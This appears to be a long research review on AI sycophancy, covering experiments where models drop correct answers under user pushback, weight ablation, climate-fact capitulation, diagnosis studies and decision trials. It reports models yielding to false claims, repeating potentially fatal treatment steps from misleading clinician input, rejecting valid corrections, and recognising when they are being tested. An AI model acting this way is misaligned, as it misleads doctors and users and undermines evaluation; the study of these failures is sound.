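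In another experiment, the prompt gave a source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. Models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, which is broadly how a sensible advisor would behave. Suppose a question has ten options, the model is 85% sure of its answer, and both it and the source spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If a source that is right 90% of the time names a different option, that option becomes about 58% likely and the model's own answer 36%, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the model's answer is still 75% likely, so the model should keep it.

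Some of the changes from right to wrong in these experiments were therefore justified. A model failed more clearly when it dropped a right answer because the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and gave no reason.

### Models that resist users also resist corrections

The earlier comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 comes from a further experiment. Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first answered wrongly and suggested the correct answers to them, so that half of all suggestions were right. Opus 5 followed 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a trustworthy source, while Sonnet 5 followed 78% and 98%.

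Each figure is the average of how often the model accepted correct suggestions and how often it accepted wrong ones. We can't recover the two rates from the average, but we can work out their limits. Even if Sonnet 5 accepted every correct suggestion, it must have accepted at least 56% of the wrong ones. In the doctor's example, an AI with Sonnet 5's average could bring the team to at most 84%, slightly less than the team would reach with an AI that never yields.

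The range is much wider for Opus 5. The team would be right about 90% of the time if every user suggestion Opus 5 accepted were correct, and about 76% of the time if every one were wrong. Opus 5 seldom gives in (21% on average), but that average doesn't show whether it gives in when the user is right. Diagnoses differ from exam questions, so these figures only illustrate how much the team's accuracy could vary at the same average.

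When the suggestions came from the trustworthy source, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Sonnet 5's behaviour is easier to defend here than when the suggestions came from the user, because it had no information showing that half the suggestions from a supposedly reliable source would be wrong. But a doctor correcting Opus 5 might fail to change its answer even by citing a textbook.

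Differences between models could reflect how confident each one was in its first answer, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself, before and after measures to reduce sycophancy. For the four frontier models, these measures were instructions that warned only about deferring to the user. For two smaller models with downloadable weights, the researchers also adjusted internal activity directly.

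The measures made models less willing to follow the user and also less willing to follow trustworthy sources, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. Larger drops in following the user came with larger drops in following the source, with a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the smaller ones. A user who tells her AI model to stop agreeing with her may therefore get a model that also accepts fewer good corrections.

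### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

The link could exist because the same parts of a model produce both behaviours. To test this, Shapira and colleagues removed some of the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from the two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They first collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to an unsupported claim or an expression of doubt. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to these replies. Let ℓ measure how unlikely the model is to produce a given reply, and let w be one weight. Setting w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

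−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

If a weight's average over the 512 examples is large and positive, removing that weight should make the model less likely to give in. The researchers left alone the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores, about one in ten million, to zero.

The models then gave in to users less often, including on new questions and under kinds of pressure that the researchers had not used to choose the weights. Their performance in reading, factual recall and programming changed little. But they became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these pointed to the correct answer.

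The researchers also chose weights a second time, using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. By comparison, two selections based on different samples of sycophantic examples shared 70 to 85%, and a selection based on recalling facts shared far fewer. So sycophancy and following a reliable source depend on some of the same weights, but much of the mechanism behind each may be separate. It may therefore be possible to reduce one without the other, though Shapira and colleagues had not found a way to do it. The experiment also used much smaller models than most people use, and nobody can run it on GPT-5.6 or Claude without access to their weights.

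### Climate facts under pressure

Exam questions are often hard, so a model might have good reason to doubt its answer. UNESCO and University College London tested models on established climate facts instead, and published the results in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a republished UN News report, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence.

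*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026), from UN News, reports that every model gave up correct answers under pressure, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. If the models were first right about 90% of the time, roughly as they were on textbook-style questions, they gave up 34 to 39% of their correct answers. The report gives no results for individual models, so it doesn't show whether a few weak ones account for much of the fall.

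Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that about eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had claimed any expertise or evidence. The figure is a share of the answers that models abandoned, not of all their answers. We might excuse a model for taking a fabricated study seriously if it can't look the study up, but a user's bare disagreement is no reason to doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

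The test shows that models give in too easily on well-established facts. It can't show which model would make the best advisor, because the researchers challenged only correct answers.

### Approval-seeking or misplaced trust

Models are usually thought to capitulate because training on people's ratings teaches them to seek approval. In *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026), UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, gives a version of this explanation, calling it a design flaw that models are "incentivised to agree with their user". Users' reactions may do little to discourage capitulation. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users tended to view exchanges favourably even when these could undermine their own judgment.

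Shapira and colleagues instead think models give too much weight to unsupported claims, whoever makes them. Their results with textbooks and professors fit this account well. If models only tended to please the user, they would be unlikely to prefer a professor's wrong answer to the user's.

Their test with a private grader provides more direct evidence. The user's false claim had a similar effect whether or not she would see the reply. The models might have missed who would see it, so the researchers checked that they had understood. In one check, a model chose between a certain 0.4 points and an option that paid 0.8 points if the user received its response and nothing otherwise. To earn the most points, it had to choose differently depending on who would see the response. The researchers report that models used the information when it mattered.

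But in both conditions, the researchers also told the models that only factual correctness would affect their score. This may have reduced any approval-seeking even when the user could see the answer, which would make the two conditions look more alike. The experiment does show that models follow a user's false claim even when they have nothing to gain from her approval.

The two explanations could both be true, since training on ratings could have taught models to give users' claims too much weight. Models followed the user's unsupported opinion more often than another person's, which is some evidence that the user has a special influence. This could reflect approval-seeking, or the models may reasonably give a first-hand opinion more weight than a second-hand one.

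Misplaced trust is a less natural explanation when the user offers only a preference. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after a pet, were good or bad. They asked each question 30 times and kept it only if the model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they asked again in new conversations in which the user said she preferred the opposite. Models reversed their verdict in 5% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, and more capable models generally did so less often.

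The preference contains no argument about whether the choice is good, so Jiang and colleagues treat every reversal as sycophancy. This is too strict for some questions, because whether a hobby or a purchase is good for someone depends partly on what she likes. The models reversed their answers more often on such topics, at rates of 31% for consumer choices and 39% for education, compared with 13% for health and 7% for the environment.

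Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with flattering feedback or with endorsing a user's moral views. Approval-seeking may therefore explain more of the sycophancy in personal conversations, and misplaced trust more of it on factual questions. Misplaced trust matters more for a doctor who wants a diagnosis. She can't protect herself from it by presenting her idea as someone else's, because the model would probably give in more often if she said her diagnosis came from a textbook.

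The user may also be unable to tell from the reply that the model has given in. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise reversals from the response text alone. Given one reply in which the model had reversed its view and one in which it had not, the best method picked out the reversal about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had forbidden the models to mention the user's preference, which made reversals harder to detect than they might be in an ordinary chat.

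### What developers report

Developers also test their own models for sycophancy and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, Sonnet 5 followed users' suggestions in 78% of cases.

Both results can be correct. Anthropic compares the model with its predecessor, which shows little about how often either one gives in. Developers may also count flattery and excessive praise as sycophancy, and a model can improve on those without becoming firmer about facts. Half the suggestions in the other test were correct, so some of the 78% were useful corrections. Anthropic also found a slight rise in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, so measures against sycophancy can apparently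 make a model more negative as well as more stubborn.

Newer models are also harder to test because they often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model linked internal signs of this awareness in Mythos 5.2 to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

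A problem similar to the audit's could affect tests of sycophancy, although the audit itself was not one. An exam question followed by a scripted "Are you sure?" looks like a test, and a model that recognises it as one might keep its answer there but give in to a doctor who objects in the middle of a long conversation. The reverse is also possible, so we can't correct the laboratory figures without observing real use.

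### What happens in real conversations

There is little evidence from real conversations. The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which uses a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

Users pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships and in 15% on average in other areas. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Because most conversations contained no pushback, these rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the sycophantic ones contained none, and a test that begins with an objection would miss these.

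The comparison doesn't prove that pushback doubles sycophancy, because relationship conversations had more of both and part of the difference may come from the subject. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral when the user gives only one side and objects to its response.

Real objections also differ from scripted ones. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, reports that in the same research, 38% of users added new details during the conversation to redirect Claude, and 15% pushed back on its analysis outright. A new detail may be a good reason for the model to change its answer, but it may also be a selective account by someone who wants a particular answer, and the model usually can't check. Doctors' objections raise a similar problem because they often include clinical arguments.

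We can't calculate a warranted or unwarranted yielding rate from these figures, because most questions about whether to leave a partner or change jobs have no known right answer, and the classifier judged only whether Claude's replies were sycophantic. Anthropic also points out that the transcripts don't show what users did afterwards. The figures are better evidence of how often users push back on advice than of how much accuracy a person loses when the model gives in.

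Anthropic used the conversations to train newer models. It identified ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations around them. Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded them. Anthropic then tested the newer models by having them continue from the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

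In one conversation, a user asked whether her text messages were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict after she objected. Opus 4.7 told her that the messages were not clingy but that she had described anxious thoughts elsewhere in the conversation, which gives her something to consider even if she disagrees. Anthropic says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data because much else changed between the two models. The comparison measured only sycophancy, so Opus 4.7 may also have become slower to accept good corrections, as happened with the models Shapira and colleagues tested.

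## Medical diagnosis: studies of AI that sees the doctor's opinion

Doctors who ask an AI model for a second opinion often tell it what they already think. One German trainee told Dreher and colleagues in an interview about using a language model to look for diagnoses the trainee had not thought of: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But mentioning the diagnoses already considered may influence the model's answer. Two connected studies measured this influence using doctors' diagnoses, and one also measured how well the doctors did.

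### A trial with the AI first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Each case described a real patient's history, examination and test results. For each one, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers out of 19 without knowing which trial group they came from.

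All the physicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with written instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The system could also produce a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticising each one.

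Physicians scored 85% on average with the AI first, 82% with the AI second, and 75% with conventional resources alone. No group worked without AI throughout, so the 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% could therefore come from physicians taking a second look at the case, or from putting less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, suggests that the 75% is a normal score. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians in that trial scored a median of 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4 as they liked. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the customised system, but experience with generative AI may also have helped, since only 8% of their physicians had never used it, compared with 32%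 in the earlier trial.

Working alone, the AI had an average score of 87% and a median of 89.5% across 30 graded answers. The median is apparently the source of the 90% in the paper's summary, but the average is the right figure to compare with the physicians' averages. Neither group of physicians scored higher than the AI alone, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The three-point difference between the two orders could also be due to chance (p = 0.22). The trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference, so it can't rule out a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than a difference in the main score would be.

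Seeing the AI's answer first might help for two reasons. Physicians who had no answer of their own yet may have relied more on the AI, which was better than they were. Or the AI may have been less useful to the AI-second group because it had read their answers. The trial can't separate these explanations, but the researchers checked whether the second was possible.

### How often the doctor's diagnoses came back

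The AI was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. The person running the sessions saw signs in the transcripts that it had not. After the trial, the researchers therefore randomly sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and counted how often all three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. This happened in 48% of the AI-second cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

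For both figures, the researchers compared the AI's lists with the first answers of physicians in the AI-second group, who had not yet seen any AI analysis. A comparison with the AI-first physicians' diagnoses would have been hard to interpret, because those physicians had already read the AI's list and could have copied from it. The 3% is therefore the overlap when a physician and the AI worked separately on the same case, and the 48% is the overlap when the AI had been given the physician's answers. Most of the gap probably comes from the AI's exposure to those answers.

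The sample is small and covers only two of the six patients. The 48% is 14 cases out of 29, and the 3% is a single case. A few physicians in the AI-second group sometimes forgot to paste in their answers, which would make the overlap look smaller than it was.

The system was set up to list five diagnoses, so if three are the physician's own, at most two can be new to her. Some repetition is reasonable, because she may have thought of a good possibility that the AI had missed. But because the list is labelled independent, she may take the repetition as confirmation.

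### Published cases with good and misleading input

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, repeated the check on a much larger scale. They used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which specialists discuss a patient before revealing the diagnosis. They tested 21 variants of eight models, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each variant answered each case 20 times in each of three conditions:

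- The model saw only the case.
- The model also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's next steps.
- The model saw a misleading version, in which the researchers had deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with mistakes that an inexperienced doctor might make.

As in the trial, the model was instructed to analyse the case independently. Even so, every variant included the correct diagnosis in its own list more often with the expert's input, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading input lowered that rate by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically reliable for 14 of the 21 variants. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o but hardly at all for the two variants of Gemini 3 Pro.

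The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis but contained no argument against it, and many models then became less likely to name that diagnosis. A doctor can therefore steer an AI away from a diagnosis she never considered.

### Why a better AI score can mean a worse team

As with numerical estimates, an AI that has seen the doctor's opinion can score better and still help her less. So a gain of 20.4 points and a loss of 5.4 don't show that doctors should share their opinions with the AI.

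GPT-4o shows the problem most clearly. It listed the correct diagnosis in 57% of runs when it saw only the case, in 92% when it also saw a doctor's list that included that diagnosis, and in 27% when the doctor's list left it out. The rise to 92% doesn't give the doctor a new diagnosis, because the correct one was already on her list. The AI can add the correct diagnosis only when she has missed it, and then its chance of doing so falls from 57% to 27%.

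Suppose a doctor's own list includes the correct diagnosis in 70 of 100 such cases, and GPT-4o behaves as it did in the experiment:

| | AI's list includes the correct diagnosis | Either list includes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI sees only the case | 57% | 87% |
| AI also sees the doctor's list | 72% | 78% |

When the AI works alone, it gives the correct diagnosis in about 17 of the 30 cases the doctor missed, but after reading her list, it does so in only 8. Its own score still rises by 15 points because it copies correct diagnoses from her in the other 70 cases.

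This calculation leaves out that the AI could also help the doctor decide which diagnosis on her list is most likely. An AI that ranks her candidates well gives her new information. In the experiment, all 21 variants were more likely to put the correct diagnosis first when they saw the expert's list. Lopez and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this improvement came from better reasoning rather than copying.

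The misleading lists were artificial, but Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 92 sets of answers that physicians had written in the trial by Everett and colleagues. In 25 of these, the physician had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. For those cases, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 96% of runs without the physicians' answers, but in only 61% when it was given them.

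Most of that loss came from one patient, for whom the rate fell from 90% to 2%. The rate stayed at 100% for three of the five patients involved, so the average depends heavily on which patients are included. In the other 67 sets, where the physician had at least part of the answer, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in more than 99% of runs with or without the physician's answers, so seeing them gave it almost no benefit.

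### Arguing with the model

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a doctor disputes the AI's diagnosis. They asked each model to choose the most likely diagnosis from its list. A scripted clinician then gave five reasons for a different diagnosis, which was the correct one if the model had chosen wrongly and a plausible wrong one if the model had chosen correctly.

This test measures both rates that matter. Lopez and colleagues call the warranted yielding rate "corrigibility" and the unwarranted yielding rate "susceptibility."

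| Model | Wrong answers given up for the correct one | Right answers given up for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama accepted nearly every argument, so the doctor could learn almost nothing from their agreement about whether she was right. GPT-5 with high reasoning kept nearly all its right answers but rejected about three in four valid corrections. It was still more selective than GPT-5 without reasoning, since it was 4.2 times as likely to yield when wrong as when right, compared with 1.9 times for the version without reasoning.

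Reasoning may not be the cause of this difference. OpenAI offers the version of GPT-5 without reasoning as a separate model, so it may also have been trained differently. The versions that do reason had very similar results, correcting 26.3 to 27.5% of wrong answers and abandoning 5.6 to 7.3% of right ones. If extra reasoning made the model less likely to change its answers, we would expect larger differences between those versions.

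The test is also narrower than the table suggests. The models had seen the expert's list earlier in the conversation, and the researchers included only runs in which the model's own list contained the correct diagnosis. The clinician's five reasons used only facts from the original case description, so they added no new findings. A model that rejected her argument might still change its diagnosis after a new test result.

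#### Better arguments, bare assertions and rank

For 20 of the 21 model variants, a plausible wrong diagnosis was more persuasive than one that the case evidence contradicted or that only an inexperienced doctor would suggest. But GPT-4o still accepted 78.5% of the inexperienced doctor's suggestions, and Llama accepted at least 95.7% of each kind of wrong diagnosis.

Models differed in how they responded when the clinician gave no reasons for a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up 16.5% of its right answers when she only stated her diagnosis and 45.7% when she explained it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up more without an explanation (73.9%) than with one (42.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Sonnet may examine stated reasons critically while treating a bare assertion as an authoritative clinical judgment.

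A doctor therefore can't assume that an AI that resists her unexplained opinion will also resist a bad argument, or the reverse. The researchers tested unexplained opinions only when the diagnosis was wrong, so we don't know whether Sonnet would also have accepted more unexplained corrections.

An objector's rank may matter more than simple doubt or a plausible argument. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o gave up 16% of its initially correct answers by the third round of simple doubt. It gave up 63% when the user made plausible but incorrect arguments about physiology, and 96% when a simulated chief of medicine objected. GPT-4o had one of the highest initial scores of the nine models, so medical knowledge did not guarantee resistance. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also started with high scores but kept most of their initially correct answers.

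### Harmful suggestions and possible remedies

The misleading input in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues also contained dangerous next steps. In one case, the patient had pernicious anaemia, in which the body can't absorb enough vitamin B12. The misleading steps included starting high-dose steroids and sending the patient home with iron tablets. Across all the cases, clinicians rated 246 such steps as harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death.

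Models often repeated these steps in their own recommendations. On average, a model repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps and 58% of the mildly harmful ones in at least one of its 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once.

One remedy is majority filtering, which means running the model many times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs. This reduced the share of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% and of mildly harmful ones from 58% to 22%. It also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

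The comparison makes the filter look better than it would be in practice. The 32% includes steps that appeared in only one of the 20 runs, which a doctor who asks once would usually not see. The filter also can't remove mistakes the model makes consistently. All 20 runs start from the same misleading input, so their errors are correlated, and with GPT-4o, 30% of the potentially fatal steps still got through.

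**Telling the AI that the doctor is unsure.** In another test, the researchers added a statement before the doctor's opinion in which she said she was not confident and might have made mistakes. They tested GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash. Misleading input had reduced GPT-5's rate of listing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the statement eliminated that drop. Sonnet's rate rose from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% it reached when it saw only the case. The models benefited from expert input as much as before.

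The researchers also tried describing the user to the AI as an inexperienced clinician who often makes mistakes, both alone and together with the doctor's statement. Across the three approaches, the share of moderately harmful steps that models repeated in most runs fell from 24% to about 1%. Potentially fatal steps were harder to suppress. GPT-5 repeated 41% of them at least once without these measures and between 37 and 52% with them.

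The doctor's statement also asked the model to do its own unbiased analysis, unaffected by her reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from her admission of uncertainty. The statement would also be strange for a confident doctor to write. Since it mostly brings the AI back to what it would have listed without her opinion, she could instead leave her opinion out of the first question.

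Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform easily. For models that conform less, they suggest treating the model's answer as a separate second opinion and not expecting much from further discussion.

### Newer models and a trial with fixed advice

The models in these studies are no longer the latest, but newer ones also change their diagnoses under pressure. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a test in which a patient, not a doctor, has a mistaken belief about the illness and presses the AI over three turns. For one of the four kinds of belief tested, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations. It adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7% of conversations and switched to some other diagnosis in 25.8%.

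When the patient believed in an invented disease, Luna adopted it in only 2.8% of conversations but still changed its leading diagnosis in 24%. Counting only the cases in which an AI adopts the user's answer can therefore miss much of the effect of pushback. A doctor may also find it harder to notice that the AI has given in when its new diagnosis differs from the one she proposed. These figures include every change of diagnosis, so they don't show how often the AI abandoned a correct one.

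*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, published June 2026) tested an AI that could not give in to physicians. In the trial, 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists, received up to ten complex kidney cases. The 53 in the AI group wrote down their diagnoses and then saw a "frozen" suggestion from GPT-5, which they could not change by arguing. The other 44 worked without AI.

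Before seeing the AI's suggestion, physicians in the AI group included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 25.4% of cases. After seeing it, they did so in 57.5%, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The gain is 32 percentage points over their own first answers, but 20 points over the group without AI. Their first answers may have been worse than the other group's because they expected help and put in less effort, or because the two groups differed by chance.

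GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1% of cases, far more often than the physicians who used it. In 178 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, but the physician corrected the answer in only 85. Incorrect suggestions did little harm, turning only one of 69 correct first answers wrong.

All of these studies used prepared case descriptions, and more realistic randomised trials are rare. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models that found only 19 randomised trials among those using real-world data. The difference could matter for the AI's independence because, in practice, the doctor usually decides what to tell it. A doctor who suspects G6PD deficiency might describe the girl's tablets in detail and forget to mention Brazil. The AI would then start from the doctor's view of the case, even without being told the suspected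 diagnosis.

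## Experiments in which people decide with an agreeable AI

The trials with physicians varied whether or when people saw the AI's advice, but not how agreeable the AI was. To find out whether an agreeable AI leads to worse decisions, researchers have to vary its agreeableness and compare what people decide. A few have done this with students and online volunteers, and their results conflict.

### Evidence of harm

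Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025, *Invisible Saboteurs*) studied novices who were likely to have mistaken ideas. In their experiment, 24 undergraduates repaired two short programs that learn from data, one to predict people's incomes and the other to predict the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and worked on one with a chatbot that validated their ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them.

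The researchers then tested each repaired program on new data. A program scored 0% if it predicted no better than the faulty version and 100% if it predicted as well as the researchers' own repair. Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, a gain too small to distinguish from no improvement.

The students relied on the two chatbots about equally, and their questions to each contained mistaken ideas at similar rates. But they followed unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and spent several rounds trying to make that code run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

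The experiment probably overstates what students would gain from an ordinary chatbot that disagreed more. Another AI model, which had access to the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both the corrective and the agreeable chatbot. An ordinary chatbot wouldn't have this information, and the agreeable one was told to agree with students despite having it. All the students came from one university, and their scores varied widely. Every student used a chatbot, so we don't know whether the agreeable one was worse than none.

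In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved similarly when students asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code. The researchers therefore had students in the main experiment write down their own ideas first and encouraged them to start from those. The harm seems to depend on students telling the chatbot an idea it can agree with.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction that people who receive examples chosen to fit their guess become surer without getting closer to the truth. They recruited 557 people online for a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind the sequence. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but the sequence also fits "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and later a third. After each sequence, they stated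 their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

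People who received random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used default GPT-5.1. Most people in every group ended with a wrong answer, so the large fall in confidence in the random-sequence group was mostly appropriate and the rise in the default group was not.

The comparison is less certain because more people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose sequences fit their guesses. If people who felt lost were more likely to leave, the 29.5% of the random group who found the rule is too high. But even if a fifth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the figure would still be about 24%, so dropout probably explains only a small part of the gap.

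Batista and Griffiths also had not planned to compare random sequences with default GPT-5.1. They had planned to compare default GPT-5.1 with sequences that contradicted the guess. That difference was smaller, and only just statistically significant in a one-sided test. The puzzle is also an extreme case because all the evidence came from the chatbot. Wason's participants could propose their own sequences, as a doctor can order her own tests.

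*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied more ordinary conversations. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance for survival in imagined emergencies. They then discussed each ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final one, which the researchers compared with experts' top six items. The first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items not on the experts' list.

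People who started with worse rankings received worse advice. The more of a person's wrong items GPT-4o repeated, the less accurate their final ranking tended to be. But the researchers did not vary what GPT-4o saw, so these are only correlations. Some items may mislead both people and GPT-4o. Everett and colleagues could estimate this overlap in their medical trial, but it can't be estimated here because GPT-4o discussed every ranking with the person who made it.

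Halfway through, all participants watched a video warning them about sycophancy. Some then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while others learned to counter sycophancy, for example by leaving their assumptions out of the question and asking for evidence. The training in countering sycophancy didn't detectably reduce how often GPT-4o repeated people's wrong items or improve their final rankings, but it did make GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. But GPT-4o had followed this group's ordering of wrong items unusually closely before the training, so part of the change may be a return to normal.

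### A large experiment with a different result

In the largest experiment, a sycophantic chatbot slightly improved people's decisions (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*). About 1,500 US adults each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks that economists often study, such as investing savings, sharing money with a stranger or estimating a tax bill.

Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They made some decisions without AI, some after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and some after talking to a more sycophantic version. The sycophantic version differed only in having an added instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The default opening message to the chatbot, which participants could edit, stated their leaning.

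The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people who talked to it ended up further from their initial leanings than people who decided alone.

To measure this, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without AI, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. On the seven tasks with an objectively correct answer, it reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version, which gave considerations that supported the participant's leaning 77% of the time, reduced the gap by only 0.03, which could be due to chance.

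Most experts had expected the opposite. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart. Only six predicted both that it would bring them closer and that more sycophancy would weaken this effect.

The 0.22 measures movement away from a leaning, not a gain in accuracy. Such movement improves a decision only if the leaning was wrong or too strong, and 23 of the tasks had no objectively correct answer to check this against. The smaller figure of 0.12 is better evidence that the chatbot helped. Participants also became 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their answers on those seven tasks, and at least some of that extra certainty was justified.

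The more sycophantic version reduced people's errors less than the ordinary version did, although the difference was not always statistically reliable. It also raised their certainty more, as we would expect if they mistook its agreement for an independent second opinion.

The conversations lasted at most four minutes and concerned decisions that few participants would have cared much about before the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more damage where people's identity is involved. For example, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that sycophancy made people in personal conflicts more convinced that they were right, though this result concerns attitudes, not accuracy.

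### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these results arises because the experiments compared the agreeable AI with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI, Bo and colleagues with a corrective chatbot, and Batista and Griffiths with examples chosen independently of the user's guess. An agreeable AI can be better than no AI and still much worse than an independent one.

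Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot that was unaware of the user's leaning, so they can't say how much the ordinary chatbot's sycophancy affected decisions. We can make a rough estimate from the two versions they did test. Raising the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77% reduced the movement away from people's leanings by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot that raised equal numbers of considerations on both sides would have moved choices by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This estimate goes beyond the range they tested, and the extra movement would not necessarily make decisions more accurate.

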